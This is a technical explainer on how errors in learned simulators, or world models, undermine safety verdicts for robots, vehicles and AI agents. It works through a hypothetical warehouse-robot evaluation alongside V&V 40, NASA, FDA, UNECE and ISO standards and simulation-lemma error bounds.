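# How errors in learned simulators affect safety evaluations

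## Learned simulators and the safety verdicts drawn from them

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that predicts what a robot, vehicle or software agent would observe a moment after an action, based on that action and the observations so far. It learns from recordings, whereas programmers build a conventional simulator by hand from equations for motion, contact and light. Developers increasingly test robots, self-driving cars and AI agents inside learned simulators and draw safety conclusions from the results.

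The tested system is the controller or agent under test (the robotics literature says "policy"), and the verdict is the safety conclusion. In ordinary simulation testing, engineers test a controller that nobody trusts yet in a simulator they have checked against physics. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a learned simulator is, like the controller, an unverified product of training. A collision-free run may therefore mean either that the controller is safe or that the simulator simulates collisions poorly.

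*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) writes the predictor as a probability distribution, $p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$, where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $h_t$ is the history, $a_t$ is the current action and $\theta$ is the network's learned weights. The important term for testing is $a_t$. A network without it can still produce a convincing next camera image, but it averages over the actions in its recordings, so its prediction is the same whether the robot brakes or accelerates. The label "world model" does not guarantee that a network takes actions as input. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts at least six different things called world models, including plain video predictors and generators of training data.

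### The main kinds

Latent-state dynamics models are the oldest modern kind of learned simulator. *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), describes how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 system compressed each image into a set of numbers (the latent state), predicted the next state from it, and trained a small controller inside those predictions. Such models take little compute to run, but people can't see a collision in the latent state, so a safety test must first convert it back into a picture or a measurement.

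Action-conditioned video models predict camera images directly. Much of the recent work on testing robots uses them because people can watch the output and controllers that work from camera images can use it directly. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists their characteristic faults: objects appear or vanish without cause, geometry drifts over long runs, contacts look physically wrong, and the same action has different effects at different times. The survey attributes these faults to the models learning the distribution of visual patterns in the training data rather than the physical laws behind them.

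A neural reconstruction starts from one recorded scene. Software fits a three-dimensional model to the recording, often as a cloud of small translucent blobs (Gaussian splatting), and then renders the scene from positions the camera never occupied. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) reconstructs a 10–20-second drive, filmed by several cameras, in about 1.5 seconds, with separate layers for the static surroundings, the moving road users and the sky. Engineers can measure part of the error by comparing the rendered scene with the recording. This gets harder when the tested car leaves the recorded path, because its cameras then capture sides of vehicles that the recording never showed. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *RECAST* by generating the missing views.

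Language models can also simulate environments. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained one to predict the text that a terminal, a web browser or a software tool would return after an agent's command. *OccuBench* (2026) uses a general language model without special training and gives it written rules, an initial state and a list of permitted tool calls.

Some simulators now combine these kinds. *Apollo World* (2026), a driving simulator, moves the surrounding traffic with reactive agents and generates the sensor views from road layouts or from renders of a reconstructed scene. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes another hybrid, OmniDreams, which generates sensor images inside a simulator whose own services handle traffic and physics. Anyone judging a result from a hybrid needs to ask how accurate each component is.

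### Why anyone tests this way

Physical trials are slow, and safety claims need a lot of them. According to *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ independent trials without a failure is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. After 20 such trials, the bound is still 13.9%. Getting it under 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and a robot whose true failure rate is 0.5% would get through that many without failing only about 22% of the time.

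Some trials are also too dangerous to run. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) studied what a robot arm does when a person's hand is next to the block it should pick up, or when scissors lie on a laptop it should close. Staging enough of these scenes puts people and equipment at risk. Conventional simulators avoid this risk, but somebody has to model every object, soft materials are hard to get right, and matching the simulator's images to real camera images can take months. For software agents, the obstacle may be an irreversible operation or a company's private system that outsiders cannot copy.

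Repeatability is a weaker reason for using learned simulators than it seems. A reconstruction lets a second controller face a street scene that will never recur, but conventional simulators commonly offer fixed random seeds and deterministic modes. Wang and colleagues found little comparable evidence about the repeatability of learned simulators, including how much the outcome changes when someone repeats a run.

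### One evaluation, and where it can go wrong

A hypothetical company wants to install a new control program in its wheeled warehouse robots, which carry bins from the shelves to a packing table along aisles where people also walk. Each delivery is one run, a collision is a failure, and the company wants to claim that the real failure rate is below 1% per run. It has trained an action-conditioned video model on recordings from its existing robots.

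An engineer picks a starting scene, say a camera frame from the end of an aisle. The control program takes in the frame and outputs a speed and a steering angle. The simulator takes in the frame and that command and generates the next frame. The control program responds to the generated frame, the simulator generates another, and so on for 100 steps. This is a closed loop: the tested system reacts to the simulator's own output, whereas in a replay the actions come from a recording and stay the same whatever the simulator shows. One complete pass is a rollout. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then labels the rollout as safe or failed. The company does this $n$ times and takes the average,

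$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\hat\tau_i),$$

where $\hat\tau_i$ is the $i$-th rollout and $J$ is 1 if the judge calls it a failure and 0 otherwise. Published evaluations of robot arms have the same skeleton. The Gemini Robotics Team used eight-second rollouts and human judges, while Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, gave the judging to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images.

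The choice of starting scenes can introduce error before the simulation runs. If the engineer draws all the starting frames from the day shift, $\hat p$ estimates the failure rate of the day shift only. Deliberately difficult scenes are useful for finding faults, but the share of them that end in failure is not a failure rate for any real warehouse, since nobody knows how often such scenes occur there.

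The transition model, which generates the next frame, is the most obvious source of error. Its mistakes feed back into its own input, so a small error in the position of a shelf at step 10 may become a large one by step 90 (compounding error). The recordings are a less obvious source. They contain the actions that the old robots took, and Oefinger and colleagues argue that the model is reliable only for combinations of observation and action that the data cover. If the old robots always braked early when a person appeared, the recordings contain almost nothing about late braking. If the new program brakes late, the simulator then has to extrapolate in exactly the runs that decide the verdict. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes the general point that a model can learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions without capturing how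 safety changes when visibility itself deteriorates.

The tested system may also react differently to generated images than to real ones. Even if every shelf and person is in the right place, a slightly smeared texture may change how the control program steers. This can make the system look either safer or less safe than it is. For example, a phantom obstacle might make the robot stop and so prevent a collision that would have happened in reality. *Cam2Sim* (2026) helps to isolate this error by running one camera-based steering network on a public road, in a conventional simulation of that road, and in the same simulation with neurally rendered camera images.

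The judge comes next, and its task is harder than in a conventional simulator, where the software can report a collision as an event. Of the 163 papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues that built a model, only 6 offered a way to query the state of objects or physical parameters while the simulation runs. So the warehouse judge has to infer contact from pictures, which won't show it if the robot's rear corner clips a shelf outside the camera's view. The judge's errors add to the simulator's, and Gao and colleagues note that a judge can label a failure as a success even when the simulator has predicted the failure correctly.

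The last error comes from finite sampling, because another batch of rollouts would give a somewhat different count. It is the only error in the chain that evaluators can estimate from the count alone.

### Rankings, rates and lists of failures

How much these errors matter depends on what the company uses the simulator for. A ranking of control programs can still be correct despite large errors, provided that they affect all the programs alike. If the simulator misses half of every program's collisions, programs with real failure rates of 0.8% and 0.4% appear to fail in 0.4% and 0.2% of runs, and their order is still right. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error favours one program. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that this can happen when a program reaches states unlike those reached by the programs used to tune the simulator,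 or when it exploits a flaw in the simulator. To show that a simulator ranks programs correctly, the company therefore has to test it on several programs whose real order is known, and these should resemble the programs to be ranked.

An absolute failure rate is harder to estimate than a ranking, because an error common to all candidates no longer cancels. Quevedo and colleagues found that their model ranked robot controllers correctly, but its success rates were too low for familiar actions and too high for unfamiliar ones. Correct rankings are therefore poor evidence for a claim like "the failure rate is below 1%". Supporting such a claim requires reference trials, run in the real world or in a trusted conventional simulator, to compare with the rollouts and measure the error.

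A list of failures found in simulation is a different kind of verdict, because each failure can be checked separately. The Gemini Robotics Team rebuilt some of its simulated accidents with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour, which confirms those failures regardless of the simulator's average accuracy. But such a list cannot show that there are no other failures. A simulator can also have the right failure rate but produce the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models with reference environments and found that agreement on outcomes did not ensure agreement on the type of failure or on the conditions under which success turns into failure.

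*GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats ranking, success prediction and risk profile as separate properties for a simulator to preserve. Published papers often show one kind of agreement and then recommend their model for a use that needs another, which Yu and colleagues call a claim/evidence mismatch.

### Fifty failures in 10,000 runs

The warehouse company wants an absolute rate. It simulates 10,000 runs of 100 steps each, and the judge marks 50 of them as failures, so $\hat p=0.5\%$. (The simulator has made a million predictions, but the sample size is 10,000: however long a run is, it counts as one trial.) The usual standard error is

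$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.005\times 0.995}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.07\%,$$

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 0.36% to 0.64%. Gao and colleagues caution that this approximation is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1 and recommend others there, such as the Wilson interval. With 50 failures the choice hardly matters; Wilson's method gives 0.38% to 0.66%. Either way the upper end is comfortably below 1%, and the result looks like a pass.

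The interval accounts for random variation (aleatory uncertainty), meaning differences between runs that would remain even if the company knew everything about its warehouse, such as whether a person steps out from behind a shelf. The interval does not account for lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). For example, a loaded robot braking on dusty concrete slides a definite distance, but the simulator may have learned the wrong one. If so, the error is in the same direction across all 10,000 runs, and averaging does not remove it. A million runs with the same share of failures would narrow the interval to between 0.486% and 0.514% without correcting the error.

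The interval also overstates the margin. If the simulator and the judge together make half of the real collisions look like successes, and raise no false alarms, then 50 failures in 10,000 runs correspond to a real failure rate of about 1%, and the company's claim no longer holds.

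## Stating the claim and how accurate the simulator must be for it

The warehouse company's claim and its other evidence determine how many real collisions its simulator and judge must catch. Engineers who rely on conventional simulation have dealt with this problem for decades, and their standards consider the decision that the simulation supports before the model itself.

### From the decision to the evidence

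The best-known example is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published for medical devices in 2018 and now calls VVUQ 40. VVUQ stands for verification (checking that the computer calculates the model correctly), validation (checking that the model matches reality well enough for its use) and uncertainty quantification (estimating how far off the output could be). According to Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, modellers had followed their own in-house practices, and the lack of agreement on how much validation was enough held back the use of simulation, especially with regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and ASME therefore developed a common procedure with device companies and software suppliers.

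ASME's publication VVUQ 40.1 is a worked example about the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shin bone (ASME, 2026). The tray comes in several sizes, and an engineer uses a simulation to find the worst-case size for a fatigue test.

Under V&V 40, the engineer first writes down the question of interest in words that someone who had never heard of the model would understand. For the tray, it might be whether every size on sale will survive the fatigue test. The engineer then defines the context of use, which is the exact question the simulation must answer and the role of that answer in the decision. Here the simulation is used only to pick a size, and a laboratory test determines whether that size survives.

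The engineer then rates the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. *Context of Use Table*, a one-page summary of these terms, suggests judging influence by considering how the decision might change without the model. The tray example shows why the two need separate ratings. If the simulation picks the wrong size, the weakest tray goes untested and may break inside a patient, so the consequence is serious. But the laboratory test would still expose a design that is weak in every size, which limits the model's influence.

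The engineer examines the model itself only at this point. V&V 40 has 13 credibility factors. Several concern the software and the numerical solution, some concern the model's form and inputs, and others concern the physical tests used for comparison, such as the number of samples and the test conditions. The last two concern applicability, meaning whether those tests measured the quantity that matters and whether their conditions resemble the context of use. The engineer sets a goal for each factor in advance, and a higher model risk calls for a stricter goal. Comparing two curves by eye might be enough for a low-risk use, while a high-risk use might need a comparison that includes the uncertainty in both the simulation and the test.

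Finally, the engineer gathers the evidence and decides whether it meets the goals. If it doesn't, CMAC's *Stage 7*, a guide that draws on ASME's framework, calls for more development or validation. The team can also reduce the simulation's influence on the decision, which lowers the goals.

The procedure sets no fixed threshold for passing, and NAFEMS's *Credibility is everything* warns that the framework will not specify how much rigour a given model needs. The team has to propose its own thresholds and persuade a reviewer to accept them.

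### What NASA, the FDA and ASME say about learned models

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), or NASA-STD-7009B, grew out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It contains 43 requirements, which a project may adapt with formal approval. Much like V&V 40, it bases a model's criticality on the consequence of the decision and the model's influence on it. The 2024 revision splits the credibility assessment in two. The capability assessment covers the model as its developers deliver it, including the origin of its data, its verification and its validation. The results assessment covers one particular use, including whether the model suits that use, where the inputs came from and how robust the results are. A company that buys a world model could get the capability assessment from the supplier, but it would have to do the results assessment itself because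 the supplier isn't familiar with the company's warehouse.

A NASA handbook approved in February 2026 explains how the standard applies to AI (NASA, 2026). Under it, machine-learned surrogates (models that approximate a slower simulation or a set of measurements) must pass the same credibility and risk evaluations as any other model when they inform critical decisions. The standard applies in most cases where the AI predicts how a real system will respond, but less to image and video generators that merely help with the work. An action-conditioned video model uses the same technology as those generators, but it falls in the first group when it predicts what a robot would see after braking.

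The handbook calls data curation perhaps the most significant part of the evidence for an AI model and lists four things to show. The developers should have enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence the use requires. The data should include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Someone should have checked the data for coincidental patterns, and the data should not be so clean that the model cannot cope with noisy inputs. The first requirement is practical for a small regression model but not for a video network with billions of parameters, because nobody can say what most of those parameters do. The warehouse company's evidence is weak on the second, because its recordings contain few collisions and little late braking.

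NASA also wants validation data that are independent of the training data. Randomly dividing frames from the same aisle on the same afternoon between the two sets would hardly make them independent. The handbook acknowledges that evaluating a model may be difficult or impossible if the supplier publishes the network's weights but keeps the training data private.

The FDA's guidance on the credibility of computational models, finalized in November 2023, builds on V&V 40 and sorts evidence into eight categories. It classes a model's agreement with the data used to set its parameters as calibration evidence, which is different from validation. This distinction is useful for learned simulators, where a low training error is calibration evidence. However, the guidance covers models based on first principles, such as physics, and excludes purely data-driven ones. A separate FDA draft from January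 2025 covers AI models in submissions about drugs and biological products, and it uses a similar sequence of question, context of use and risk.

ASME has no equivalent yet. None of the 11 documents in its March 2026 list is devoted to machine-learned models. The closest is VVUQ 60.1, a guideline for choosing physics simulation software, whether based on theory or empirical data. Following it is no substitute for validating a particular trained network.

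### The road-vehicle rules of 2026

Credible simulation is becoming a legal requirement for self-driving vehicles. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted a global framework for automated driving, which has two parts with different legal routes (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is still formally a draft and will count as adopted six months after the notice of July 30, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object (United Nations, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each signatory then starts its own process to take all or part of such a regulation into national law, or gives notice that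 it cannot (NHTSA, 2026, *Notice and Request for Comment*).

Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by a company that sells testing software, quotes several relevant paragraphs of Regulation No. 185. Assessors check whether virtual, track and real-world results together cover enough to support the safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that the vehicle is safe. They also check whether the set of tests is suitable as evidence, "in particular in terms of coverage, consistency, and relevance". These paragraphs don't specify how closely a simulator must match reality with a figure, but they make it hard to base a safety case on simulation alone.

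Earlier European rules define credibility in more detail. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles divides it into five properties: what the simulation can do and at what risk (capability), how well it reproduces the target data (accuracy), how sound its data and algorithms are (correctness), what training its users need (usability), and whether it suits the assessment (fitness for purpose). The United Nations rules for driver-assistance systems have their own principles for assessing virtual toolchains. The manufacturer still has to choose an accuracy threshold and justify it.

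The authorities may also run virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the relevant paragraph in April 2026, under which such tests should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. For a learned simulator, that requires knowing its validity envelope, the conditions, actions and run lengths for which someone has shown it to be accurate enough.

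On October 7, the international standards body ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, which specifies a method for qualifying virtual test environments. It applies to open-loop configurations, in which the tested system's output does not affect what happens next, and closed-loop configurations, in which it does. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that qualification covers the environment's performance, development process and usage. The qualification result can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

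The specification excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor or vehicle-dynamics models. This exclusion matters a great deal for learned simulators. In a conventional simulator, it is a sensible division of labour. A team validates the camera model against real cameras and the braking model against real brakes, and ISO's method then covers the assembled environment. In a video world model, however, a single network simulates the camera, the brakes, the floor and the people in the aisle.

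The specification leaves evidence about components to other procedures, but a simulator that is a single network has no components for those procedures to validate. The specification can be read as covering the network in full, since the network is itself the virtual test environment. Even so, an assessor who follows the method exactly would have less evidence about a learned simulator of this kind than about a conventional one. The sensible response is to demand more from the tests of the whole environment. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the specification, told Highways News that he hoped it would "develop further to cover the latest advances in simulation methods".

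Regulators have begun to discuss single networks as the system being tested rather than the simulator. GlobalAutoRegs lists a paper from Japan, for an October 2026 meeting, about driving systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. The paper raises the difficulty of seeing how such a model decides, reproducing its behaviour and tracing the cause of an accident. These difficulties apply equally to a learned simulator.

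### Four assumptions that learned simulators strain

The first is that a simulator has separable components. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) describe the documents that should establish the credibility of one sensor model, and anticipate similar documents for every other element of the toolchain. NASA likewise recommends assessing each sub-model and then the integrated whole.

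An evaluator can imitate a component test on a world model by choosing the inputs. To test braking, the warehouse engineer commands a full stop in an empty aisle and measures the stopping distance in the generated frames. The result may not hold in other scenes. A conventional simulator runs the same braking code whether or not a person is in view, but in a network, a person's presence may change how the floor, the shelves and the robot's own motion look in the next frame. The engineer therefore has to repeat the test with people in the aisle, with heavy loads and in poor light. Hybrid simulators such as Apollo World, which moves traffic with separate agents, are easier to assess because they keep some of the separation between components.

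According to Machine Design, ASME uses "verification" to mean comparing a computer model with the underlying mathematical equations. A learned simulator has no equations of motion to compare it with. Under NASA's looser definition, verification means checking that a model complies with its requirements and specifications, and engineers can still do some of this for a learned simulator. They can check that the training code does what its documentation describes, that the frame rate is right, and that steering angles recorded in degrees are not read as radians. But equations also give engineers a reason to trust a model somewhat beyond its tests. If a braking model with the right physics works for loads of 20 and 40 kilograms, it will probably work for 30, and perhaps for 50. There are much weaker grounds for extrapolating to 50 kilograms with a network, so the evaluator needs reference trials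 at that load.

Conventional simulations also allow a numerical convergence check. The engineer halves the time step and looks at how much the answer changes. For a method whose error shrinks in proportion to $h^k$, where $h$ is the step size, the remaining error in the finer solution is roughly

$$\frac{|u_{h/2}-u_h|}{2^k-1},$$

where $u_h$ and $u_{h/2}$ are the two answers. If a second-order method ($k=2$) gives stopping distances of 1.30 and 1.24 metres, the finer answer is off by about 2 centimetres, compared with the exact solution of the equations. A network that learned to predict frames a tenth of a second apart has no such dial. Asking it for frames a twentieth of a second apart only takes it outside its training. More data and a larger network may well improve it, but toward the distribution of the recordings, including whatever is missing from them. Engineers can still vary the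 random seed, the numerical precision or the number of sampling steps per frame. This shows whether the answer is stable. It could be stable and wrong.

Of the four assumptions, a fixed version is the easiest to keep with a learned simulator. NASA's procedure has a formal release, after which someone must evaluate and authorise each change. The company can freeze the network's weights, the sampling settings and the judge, although this is harder if it rents the simulator as an online service, since the supplier may update it. A change to a learned simulator can also affect more of its behaviour. Replacing the camera model in a conventional simulator doesn't change how it simulates braking, whereas retraining a world model on night-shift recordings may alter how it predicts braking by day. After retraining, the engineer has to repeat at least the parts of the comparison with reference trials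 on which the verdict depends, because the old results are evidence about a different simulator.

### Should evaluators use the standards anyway?

There are good arguments for this approach. The early steps of V&V 40 do not depend on equations or components, and they force a team to write down what it wants to claim before it sees the results. NASA has already decided not to exempt learned models. There is also a legal argument for basing the duty to validate on how a model is used. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* treats the validity of the learned environment as a third object of oversight, alongside what an AI system generates and what it may do. Under its voluntary framework, validation is necessary when a system's inferences move physical equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification, regardless of the type of model. Whoever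 deploys the system must establish the environment's validity beforehand and record the simulator version. Basing the duty on use fits well with V&V 40. A rule for "world models" as a class would be hard to apply because people use the term so loosely.

A team can follow the standards faithfully and still not know how wrong its simulator is. ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* makes this objection about conventional models. Credibility in the ASME and NASA sense depends on whether the team carried out appropriate checks, and a fully compliant model may still lack an error measure for the quantity the decision depends on. ESRD has an interest here because it sells simulation software, but the objection is sound. NASA rates each factor from 0 to 4, and according to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a 4 for validation means that all outputs "compare favorably" with data from the real system,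 with no percentage given.

Learned simulators make the problem worse because several of V&V 40's factors concern numerical error in solving equations, and a team could mark these "not applicable". It could then score well on documentation and version control and get a respectable profile for a simulator that has never produced a realistic collision. The assessment therefore has to depend almost entirely on the factors that still apply, above all the comparison with reality and its relevance to the context of use.

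The objection is a good reason to add to the standards but a poor reason to ignore them. The evaluator can keep the sequence of steps, the separate assessment of each use and the duty to report violated assumptions, and add a numerical accuracy goal for the quantity in the claim. Researchers have started to write requirements specifically for learned simulators, including a five-level ladder of admissibility. Statisticians also have methods for accounting for the gap between model and reality (model discrepancy) in the final estimate, but a team must say what the estimate is for before these methods or the requirements can help.

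### The warehouse claim, worked through twice

The company wants to know whether fewer than 1% of deliveries in this warehouse would involve a collision under the new control program. It could rely on the simulator as its only evidence, or it could also build a test track with shelves and dummies and use the simulator to choose which scenes to test there.

| | Simulator as sole evidence | Simulator in support of track tests |
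|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Estimate the collision rate from 10,000 runs | Pick the 30 hardest of 500 scenes, to stage on the track |
| Influence | High: without the simulator there is no basis for a decision | Low to moderate: the collision rate comes from other, randomly drawn track runs |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High: a robot may injure someone | High, for the same reason |
| Most harmful error | Collisions that look like successes, in any kind of scene | One kind of dangerous scene that always looks harmless |
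| Accuracy goal | Report at least two-thirds of real collisions | Put nearly all known dangerous scenes among the 30 |

The two-thirds comes from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the real collision rate, $s$ the failure sensitivity (the share of real failures that the simulator and judge together report as failures) and $f$ the share of harmless runs that they wrongly report as failures. The expected simulated rate is then

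$$q=sp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

For a given $q$ below $s$, the real rate $p$ is highest when there are no false alarms, so the cautious estimate is $p=q/s$. The upper end of the company's interval for $q$ was 0.66%, so $s$ has to be above 66% for $p$ to stay below 1%.

How could the company show that? It needs real collisions to compare with. If the simulator and judge report all of 8 independent, representative collisions, the 95% lower bound on $s$ is $0.05^{1/8}$, or about 69%, which is enough. If they miss one, the company needs at least 12. (The uncertainties in $q$ and $s$ also add up, so the combined claim holds with somewhat less than 95% confidence.)

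At a real collision rate of 0.5%, the company would have to make about 1,600 real deliveries to see 8 collisions. Seeing 8 collisions in 1,600 deliveries puts the 95% upper bound on the real rate at about 0.9%, so the deliveries would prove the claim without a simulator. If the simulator is the only evidence for the claim, it saves real trials only if the company can get collisions without making so many deliveries, say by staging them with dummies, or can reuse the measured sensitivity for later control programs. The company would then have to show that staged collisions resemble natural ones, or that later programs cause the same kinds of collisions as the first.

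When the simulator has the supporting role, the track runs have to establish the collision rate, which takes 299 randomly drawn deliveries without a collision, or 1,000 with no more than four. The track must also resemble the warehouse, which V&V 40 would treat as a question of applicability, as it would for any physical test. A simulator that misses half the collisions in every kind of scene does no harm here, because it still ranks the hardest scenes highest. False alarms waste some track time.

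The danger is a gap in the recordings. If they contain no forklifts at blind corners, the simulator may rate every such scene as easy, and none will make the list of 30 for the track. The company can guard against this by reserving some of the places for scenes that warehouse staff pick from the incident log, whatever their simulated score. It also has to leave these deliberately difficult scenes out when it calculates the failure rate.

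## How small prediction errors grow over a simulated run

The warehouse company has few real collisions to compare its simulator with, but it has many single steps, about a hundred in each recorded delivery. The engineer can give the simulator a real frame and the command that followed it, then compare the generated next frame with the recorded one. This easy test would be enough if a small error per step guaranteed a small error in the estimated failure rate. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains controllers by trial and reward, have proved theorems of this kind because they often train controllers inside learned models.

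### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the best-known of these theorems, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It concerns one controller running in a real world and a simulated one, which have the same states and actions but different probabilities for what happens next. At each step the controller earns a reward between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size, where the discount $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. The controller's value is the expected total of these discounted rewards. It can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which researchers call the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that count. For $\gamma=0.99$, the effective horizon is 100.

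The error per step is the L1 distance between the real and simulated probabilities of the next state, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. For example, if a person has a 3% chance of stepping into the aisle in the next instant in reality but a 2% chance in the simulator, and nothing else differs, the error is $0.01$ for stepping plus $0.01$ for not stepping, or $0.02$. The lemma assumes that the error is at most $\epsilon$ in every state.

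The proof takes a few lines if the rewards are the same in both worlds. Let $D$ be the largest gap between the real and the simulated value of any state. One step sends at most $\epsilon/2$ of the probability to the wrong states, and ending up in the worst state instead of the best one costs at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ after discounting. Where the step goes right, the values from there on can still differ by $D$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma D$. So

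$$D\le\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D\le\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon is squared in the bound because a longer run has more steps at which an error can occur, and each error can spoil more future reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some researchers keep their rollouts to fewer than 10 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the bound on the gap is 99, which rules out almost nothing because the value itself can't be more than 100.

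### A tight bound, applied to failure rates

Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the lemma's usual proof gives a looser bound than necessary. The proof allows another $\epsilon/2$ of the probability to be misplaced at every step, so after enough steps the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the real and simulated distributions still share.

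To calculate this overlap, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and add them up. After one step the overlap is at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta=\epsilon/2$. At the next step, the part that still agreed passes through two sets of transition probabilities that themselves agree on at least $1-\delta$, so at least that fraction of it survives. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. This never falls below zero, whereas the error in the old recursion grows without limit. The resulting bound on the value gap is

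$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

which is about 49.7 for the same numbers that gave 99.

The overlap also gives a bound on failure rates. Treat failure as an absorbing state, one that a run never leaves, so that a robot that has collided counts as collided until the end. The failure rate over $H$ steps is then the probability of being in that state at step $H$. Two distributions can't differ about any event by more than the part in which they fail to overlap, so

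$$|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}}|\le 1-(1-\delta)^H.$$

With $\delta=0.001$ and 100 steps, the gap can be as large as 9.5 percentage points. The company's simulated rate is 0.5% and it wants to claim less than 1%, so the gap must be under 0.5 points, which requires a $\delta$ of about 0.00005. If the company instead starts from 0.66%, the upper end of the sampling interval, the gap must be under 0.34 points, which requires a $\delta$ of about 0.000034. Both values of $\delta$ assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

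For small $\delta$ the bound is approximately $\delta H$, so it grows linearly with the length of the run. The bound in the simulation lemma grows quadratically because rewards add up over the steps, whereas a run can only fail once. For the same guarantee over ten times as many steps, $\delta$ must be ten times smaller.

No proof can tighten this bound without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr show this for values with a two-state example that also applies to the warehouse. Suppose that every step of a real delivery has a 0.01% risk of collision, and that the simulator is perfect except that it never generates a collision. Its $\delta$ is 0.0001, which would be exceptionally accurate for a learned model. Yet its failure rate is zero, when the real rate is about 1%.

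### Average error, and a new control program

So far $\delta$ has had to hold in every state, so a single blind corner where the simulator is badly wrong sets $\delta$ for the whole warehouse, even if robots hardly ever go there. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) presents a version of the bound that needs only an average over the states and actions that the tested system reaches in reality. For a failure rate, the gap is then at most $H$ times the average $\delta$ per step. Jiang notes that linear growth is the best that methods trained on single steps can achieve in general.

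The company can't calculate this average from recordings of the old control program. If the new program brakes late in front of people 20 times as often, errors in those scenes count 20 times as much in its average as in the old program's.

Another version of the bound adds a penalty for the difference between the two programs. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combine the model's average error on the training distribution, $\epsilon_m$, with the policy divergence $\epsilon_\pi$. The divergence is the largest difference, in any state, between the old and new programs' probabilities of choosing each action, measured in the same way as $\delta$. Their bound is for accumulated rewards and has the squared horizon again. For a failure rate, the same reasoning takes three comparisons. Replacing the new program with the old one inside the simulator changes the failure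 rate by at most $H\epsilon_\pi$. Moving the old program from the simulator to reality changes it by at most $H\epsilon_m$, and replacing the old program with the new one in reality costs another $H\epsilon_\pi$. Altogether,

$$|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}}|\le H(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi).$$

If the two programs differ in 1% of their decisions, the divergence term alone is $2\times100\times0.01=2$, or 200 percentage points, although the rate can't exceed 100%. If both programs are deterministic and disagree in even one state, $\epsilon_\pi=1$. The divergence term is just as large with a perfect simulator, where the real gap is zero. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) makes this criticism and adds that researchers can use such bounds to decide how to train a model but not when to trust it.

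Janner and colleagues call their own analysis overly pessimistic. Taken literally, it implies that the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all. To measure how well a model generalises, they therefore trained it on data from one controller and recorded its error as the controller changed. The error rose as the controller diverged from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. Substituting the measured error for $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$ gave a bound that could justify short rollouts. A safety evaluator can do the same, but only with real recordings of the new program, or of programs much like it.

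### Why nobody can measure δ for camera images

To use any of these bounds, an engineer would need a value for $\delta$. The same frame never occurs twice in the recordings, so they contain only one next frame for any recorded frame and command. That isn't enough to determine the real distribution of next frames and compare it with the simulator's.

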